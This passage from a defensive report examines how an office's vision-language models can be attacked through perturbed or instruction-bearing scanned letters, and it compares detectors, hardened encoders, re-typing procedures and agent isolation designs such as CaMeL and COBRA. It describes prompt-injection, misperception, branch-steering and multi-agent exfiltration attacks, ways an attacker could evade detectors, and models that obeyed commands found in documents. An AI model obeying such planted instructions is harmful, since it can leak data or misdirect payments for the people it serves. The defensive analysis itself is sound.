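The test of hidden instructions used 25 clean photographs and 300 perturbed with the method from *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*. The jailbreak test used 200 of each. Zhong and colleagues report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. DE-FIVE reached about 95% for hidden instructions and 95% to 96% for jailbreaks on two open models, LLaVA-1.6 and Phi-3. The Fourier score alone, which doesn't need the encoder, reached 87% on LLaVA-1.6 in both tests.

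The share of genuine letters that the detector would flag depends on where the office sets the threshold, so it can't be calculated from AUROC alone. Zhong and colleagues report no false-positive rate, but we can estimate one if we assume that the scores of clean and malicious images follow bell curves of equal width. With the AUROC of 95.35% for hidden instructions on LLaVA-1.6, a threshold that catches 90% of malicious images would also flag about 13.7% of clean ones.

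Take the earlier example of an office that receives 100,000 letters a year, ten of them altered. If π is the share of altered letters, t the share of these that the detector catches and f the false-positive rate, the probability that a flagged letter is really altered is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.9}{0.0001 \times 0.9 + 0.9999 \times 0.137} \approx 0.07\%$$

The detector would catch nine of the ten altered letters and flag about 13,700 genuine ones. If the threshold were raised until only 1% of genuine letters were flagged, there would still be about 1,000 false alarms, and the detector would catch only five altered letters. These numbers depend on the assumed bell curves, and actual results could be better or worse.

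The published data include too few clean photographs to establish the detector's false-positive rate. With only 25, even a detector that raised no false alarms in the test could have a true rate as high as 11%. Zhong and colleagues paired each image with 20 questions, but the detector scores only the image, so the questions add no independent evidence. They also chose α by comparing results that appear to come from the same test images, which tends to make a method look slightly better than it is.

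Scanned letters would need a separate test, because type has sharp edges and halftone dots add fine detail. A more serious gap is that no attacker in the study knew about the detector. One who did could optimise the perturbation to keep the detector's score low as well.

### Encoders trained on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the model itself. During training, a program repeatedly computes the worst perturbation it can find for each image, and the model learns to give the right answer anyway. If θ stands for the model's weights and L for its error on an image x with the correct answer y, the aim is

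$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In 2024, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues published Robust CLIP, which applied this idea to the vision encoder alone. Their method, FARE, trains the encoder to give a perturbed image nearly the same embedding that the original CLIP gives the clean version. Developers can then put the new encoder into an existing vision-language model without retraining the rest.

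Malik and colleagues argue that staying so close to the original embeddings limits how resistant an encoder can become. They retrained LLaVA around encoders that other researchers had trained from the start on attacked images and captions from the web. The table shows scores on clean images and under the stronger of their two attacks at 8/255.

| Vision encoder in LLaVA | Text questions, clean | Text questions, attacked | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked |
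|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 42.9% | 0.0% | 121.3 | 1.6 |
| FARE | 31.0% | 5.7% | 108.7 | 17.9 |
| Web-trained, large | 39.0% | 16.4% | 120.3 | 53.1 |
| Web-trained, huge | 42.3% | 17.8% | 122.7 | 57.2 |

The best encoder reads clean text about as well as ordinary CLIP. Zhang and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off between accuracy on clean images and resistance to attack, and these results suggest that more training data can shrink it. The encoder is also larger than the CLIP model in the comparison, so size may account for part of the improvement. Under attack, a model using this encoder still answers fewer than one in five text questions correctly.

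Malik and colleagues then trained the language part on attacked images too, using the large web-trained encoder. Average accuracy over four collections of questions rose from 25.9% to 30.2% under the stronger attack and fell by 2.5 points on clean images. The same training lowered the clean-image accuracy of a model with ordinary CLIP from 54.5% to 36.5%, and that model still scored zero under attack.

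For the clerk, attacks that make a model produce a chosen text are a greater concern than attacks that cause any error. Malik and colleagues tested such attacks on 25 photographs, with three target captions each. Nearly all succeeded against ordinary CLIP, and at 8/255 most also succeeded against FARE. The models with the web-trained encoder largely resisted the attacks. This is probably the most promising result for any hardened model here, although it comes from a few photographs and short captions.

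Resistance tends to fade when changes to an image exceed the budget used in training, which was 4/255 for these encoders. *SmoothShift* includes results for another hardened version of LLaVA, which answered 14.9% of text questions correctly at 4/255, compared with 10.9% for ordinary LLaVA. At 16/255, the figures were 5.0% and 4.1%. On clean text, the hardened model answered only 25.3% of questions correctly, roughly half as many as ordinary LLaVA. An attack designed for print will often need changes larger than the training budget.

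Hardening can also reduce accuracy on unusual images that nobody has attacked. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on natural variation in classification, marking out objects and answering questions, and found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. Crumpled or badly lit pages are natural variations, so an office would have to test a hardened model on its own scans. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also replaces the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA with a hardened one.

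Partial resistance helps less when an attacker can keep trying. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker facing a defence that stops 95% of attempts can prepare several versions and use one that works. An attacker who sends letters by post may be unable to test them first, but can send more than one. If each letter had an independent 5% chance of success, 50 letters would give a 92% chance that at least one succeeded.

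### Refusing orders and misreading figures

Developers can also train a model to treat instructions in images as untrusted. *Render Before Reading* found that training affects how much authority a model gives to such text, so this kind of training should be able to reduce that authority. Haiku 5.5 carried out none of the commands in Liu and colleagues' page images, but their test doesn't show which part of its training caused this.

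Developers publish safety tests of new models in documents called system cards. A low success rate for prompt injection in a system card applies to scanned letters only if the testers put the commands in images. Typed commands can give a very different result, as they did for GPT-5-nano in Liu and colleagues' test. A test with readable commands in images would still leave out computed perturbations. Bailey and colleagues' images made a model write a chosen sentence without containing any words, so training a model to ignore written commands would not address them.

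Training a model to resist hidden instructions has even less effect on misperception. Suppose a perturbation makes a model read an invoice total of 1,300 as 1,800. When a clerk asks for the total, the model answers "1,800". The image contains no command and the request is harmless, so the model has nothing to refuse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training a model to behave well is irrelevant to their attacks, because the model already reports honestly what it perceives.

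Zhang and colleagues suggest cryptographic signatures that tie a photograph to the camera that took it. A signature from an office scanner could similarly show that nobody had altered the file after scanning, but it would still be valid if the sender had printed the perturbation on the letter.

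## Procedures that support or replace inspection by eye

A clerk can stop a hidden message without finding it. The theory behind this comes from the *prisoners' problem*, which Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983 and published in *The Prisoners’ Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1984). Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads all their messages and will punish them if he notices anything suspicious, so they have to hide the plan in messages that look innocent.

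In *On The Limits of Steganography*, Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) explain that Simmons used the story to interest academics in a classified problem. The US and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to count missiles. Each had to make sure that the other's equipment couldn't also secretly transmit the missiles' locations.

### Destroying a message without finding it

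A *passive warden* only reads messages, while an *active warden* also changes them. Twentieth-century postal censors deleted lovers' X's from letters, moved the hands of watches in shipments and reworded telegrams. One censor, who hadn't decoded anything, changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased". The reply asked, "is father dead or deceased?", so the exact wording had evidently mattered.

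Anderson and Petitcolas describe a way of hiding data in a picture that is harder to detect but easier to destroy. The sender uses a secret key to choose k pixels and hides one bit in whether an odd or even number of their last binary digits are 1. This means changing at most one pixel by one brightness step. If 60% of the single digits in a picture are 1, groups of three contain an odd number of 1s in 50.4% of cases, so a warden looking for an imbalance would find almost none. But suppose the warden flips each last digit with probability q. The hidden bit then survives with probability

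$$\frac{1+(1-2q)^k}{2}$$

With q at 10%, a bit stored in one pixel survives 90% of the time, but a bit spread over ten pixels survives only 55%, barely better than chance. The warden doesn't need the key, or even to know whether there is a message.

If the warden can make only small changes, some of the hidden message may still get through, because the sender can repeat it or add error correction. Anderson and Petitcolas conclude that a warden can block the channel completely if he understands the messages as well as the prisoners do and can separate their content cleanly from everything else. This is often possible for a typed letter, because an office that needs only the words can discard the exact shade of the paper, the shapes of the letters and everything in the margins.

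### Re-typing the page

In the most thorough version of this procedure, the office converts the scan to pure black and white, runs text recognition and has a person check the result against the paper. It then typesets the text again in a standard font and gives the model only the new page. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure against hidden instructions, so the table shows what should follow from how each step works.

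| Step | Removes | Leaves | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | Grey noise and faint ink on blank paper | Dark marks, altered letter shapes | Photographs, shading, pencil, pale stamps |
| Text recognition | Small changes to strokes and spacing, marks that aren't letters | Words, including recognition errors | Figures, signatures, most layout |
| Check by a person | Errors and hidden text that the person notices | Errors the person misses, visible instructions | Staff time |
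| New page | All remaining traces of the old pixels | Choice of words, visible instructions, missed errors | The link to the signed original |

Suppose the software turns every pixel with a brightness below 128 black and every other pixel white.

| Part of the page | Brightness in the scan | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Blank paper | 250 | 255 |
| Faint lettering | 230 | 255 |
| Darker grey mark | 120 | 0 |
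| Edge of a letter | 132 | 255 |
| The same edge, darkened by 8 steps | 124 | 0 |

Conversion to pure black and white erases the faint lettering but makes the darker mark as black as the type. At the edge of the letter, it turns a change of 8 brightness steps into a change of 255. The conversion can therefore strengthen a perturbation around the letters while erasing it from blank paper. An attacker who expects the conversion could concentrate the perturbation on the edges.

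The threshold also has to stay fixed. Many programs set a separate threshold for each part of the page to cope with shadows. In an area that contains only faint lettering, such a program could set the threshold to 240 and turn the lettering black.

Printed grey causes another problem because it consists of black dots. At 300 dots per inch, each scanner pixel covers four dot positions from a 600-dot-per-inch printer. Ignoring blur, a lone round dot covers at most 39% of the pixel, so the pixel has a brightness of about 155 and becomes white. Two touching dots can cover 64%, which lowers the brightness to about 91 and turns the pixel black. Faint lettering could therefore survive as scattered specks unless the software blurs the scan slightly first.

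Text recognition software discards the specks unless it mistakes them for characters. The software is also the attacker's main remaining target, since perturbations have made both Tesseract and Calamari-OCR read false words chosen in advance. Having a person compare the transcript with the paper is meant to catch those words. This is much easier than looking for hidden marks, because any faint instruction the software reads appears in the transcript in ordinary type. The checker should look first for words in the transcript that aren't on the paper, then for words on the paper that are missing from the transcript.

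Software that read 99.9% of characters correctly would make two or three errors on a page of 2,500 characters. These errors would give checkers regular practice, which people searching for very rare targets don't get. An attacker's false digit could look like one of these errors, but this doesn't matter if the checker corrects it.

The office can give the model the re-typed text as characters or as a picture. Characters convey the text more accurately, but models tend to follow typed instructions more readily than those in page images, so a picture of the re-typed page would be somewhat safer.

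#### What re-typing can't remove

Re-typing preserves the sender's choice of words, which can also carry a code. A sender might encode one bit by choosing between "can" and "is able to". Anderson and Petitcolas also suggest encoding a message in the places that a short story mentions, so that an inspector could remove it only by rewriting the plot.

Codes of this kind work only if the receiver can decode them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) defines hidden communication as a system whose sender and receiver share a key. An ordinary vision-language model has no such key, so plain instructions in the text are a more immediate concern. Re-typing preserves them, and a checker who only compares words has no reason to remove them.

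Re-typing also separates the words from any proof of who sent them. Simmons's hidden channel in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* relies on a similar conflict. A message carries r bits of authentication, which show that it is genuine. The sender can use l of these bits for hidden data, which leaves r − l for authentication. A warden who scrambled all r bits would destroy both the hidden data and the authentication. An office can keep the signed letter for its records, but a model that receives only the re-typed text can't check the signature.

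### Better views and second opinions

Re-typing works poorly for a floor plan or a form whose meaning depends on its layout, but the office can still help the person who inspects the image.

The simplest aid is to show inspectors the image the model receives, after software has resized, cropped or otherwise changed it. Trail of Bits recommended this for text that appears only when software shrinks an image. The preview has to come from the last step before the vision encoder. If the software cuts a page into tiles, the inspector should see each tile, enlarged without smoothing. The preview would expose lettering that becomes readable in the smaller image, but it wouldn't reveal what a wordless perturbation makes the model do. No published trial appears to have measured how many more attacks people catch with such a preview.

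Another possibility is to have two unrelated systems read the page and to flag differences between their answers. Many perturbations transfer poorly between systems, so one that fools the first may not fool the second.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of cross-checking for AI agents that operate a computer from screenshots. One model located things on the screen, and a second model checked its answer against the screenshot and the instruction. With this check, the protected agent used 6.57 times as many tokens as an unprotected one. The researchers then changed the pixels of an advertising banner so that the first model gave false coordinates with a plausible explanation. The second model accepted the answer, even though the researchers had set it to favour security and tolerate many false alarms.

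The second model reviewed an answer, which is a weaker test than reading the screen independently. For a letter, both systems should transcribe the page without seeing each other's work, and ordinary software should compare the transcripts. Foerster and colleagues didn't test this arrangement. An attacker who knew both systems could optimise for both, as Bailey and colleagues did when they made one image work on LLaVA and InstructBLIP.

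Agreement doesn't prove that a reading is right either, as the two models' matching answers to Decoy Font show. Ordinary reading errors will also often make two transcripts differ. If each system reads 99.9% of characters correctly and makes independent errors, their transcripts of a 2,500-character page will differ in about five places. For a ten-digit account number, the chance of a difference is only about 2%, so the comparison is more practical for a few important fields than for whole pages.

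A trusted original gives the office a more reliable reference. Comparing the text avoids having to align two scans, and it works even if the office has the original only as a file. The comparison protects against someone who altered the letter on its way from an honest sender. If the sender is the attacker, the original may contain the same perturbation or false figure. For an invoice, the office's own purchase order and its record of the supplier's bank account are better references.

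### Keeping the reader away from the tools

An office can also assume that hidden instructions will sometimes deceive the model, and limit the damage they can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that once a model has read untrusted material, nothing in that material should be able to trigger a harmful action. The paper proposes six ways to build systems on this principle.

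In one example, a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and e-mail them to the accounting department. An unprotected agent might follow an instruction in one file and send other files to an attacker. In the safer design, a separate model reads each file and may answer only whether it is an invoice. Ordinary software then collects the matching files. The model can still mistake a malicious file for an invoice, but that file can't affect how the other files are read or make the agent send them elsewhere.

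They apply a similar design to job applications, where candidates might hide instructions in tiny or white text. One model reads each CV and fills in fixed fields, such as years of experience. A field that accepts only a number cannot hold an instruction, though the number can be false.

The separation has to be in the software that controls the tools. Telling a model to treat a page as data is much weaker, and several of Liu and colleagues' models followed commands in documents despite such an instruction.

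CaMeL, a system published in 2025, takes the separation further. A privileged model receives the user's request but not the document, and writes a program to carry out the task. A quarantined model reads the document but can't use any tools. The software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and can block values from untrusted sources. The quarantined model's output can still supply values to the program, but it can't add steps. This should hold even if the attack is a perturbation without words, because the privileged model never receives the document.

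#### Measured protection and cost

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models with attacks that adapted to each defence. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeed. CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but on four of the five models it caused the largest loss of ordinary performance. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median task also took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence.

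Attacks succeeded much less often when the user's request was more precise. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside material, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list", compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two kinds of more precise request. A clerk should therefore ask an agent for the deadline in a letter instead of telling it to follow the letter's instructions.

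CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes material to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues put a malicious instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent read the database, and a coordinating agent inserted a summary into its request to a third agent, which could send messages. Although all three agents used CaMeL separately, the third treated the whole request as trusted and e-mailed the data to the attacker. An office would create the same risk if it pasted re-typed text into another model's instructions.

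The researchers' remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels, which the software keeps apart. They measured attacks on one set of tasks and the loss of performance on another. The table gives averages for five models.

| Protection | Successful attacks | Loss of successful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | – |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 points |
| Separate channels between agents as well | 0.0% | 24.8 points |

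The full protection lowered scores less for stronger models, by about 14 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, so this test shows little about how well the system would protect it from a better attack.

The drawbacks are greater for agents that work from screenshots, because the planner has to anticipate screens it will never see. Foerster and colleagues report that their version of CaMeL kept up to 57% of a large commercial model's performance when allowed five attempts at each task. On the first attempt, the protected agent completed 28% of the same tasks. Even without the second model, it used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

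The fixed plan must also contain choices, such as approving a request if a form is complete. An attacker can then cause the wrong choice by giving false information, without adding any instruction. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, found that such attacks succeeded in 89.5% of cases against an agent with separate planning and reading models. Before any untrusted material is read, their system, COBRA, fixes which sites and tools the agent may use and which values it may send in each branch of the plan. If no trusted source can supply an important value, COBRA asks the user.

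None of the 199 attacks on COBRA succeeded. It kept 97% of the ordinary performance of the agent with separate models, which is a weaker result than keeping 97% of an unprotected agent's performance. The researchers designed both COBRA and the test, and their attackers couldn't see the plan for a particular task or adapt to it. None of these evaluations used printed and scanned letters.

Requiring a person's final approval for risky actions can help, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe ones. The approver also needs to see the original page, because a screen that shows only the model's reading of an invoice will repeat any false total in that reading.

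An office could allow payments only to accounts already on file and only up to the amount on the purchase order. This would block the transfer if a perturbation changed the account number to one not on file. But if the model misread an invoice for 1,300 as 1,800 and the order allowed up to 2,000, the office would still pay 1,800 unless someone checked the total against the paper.
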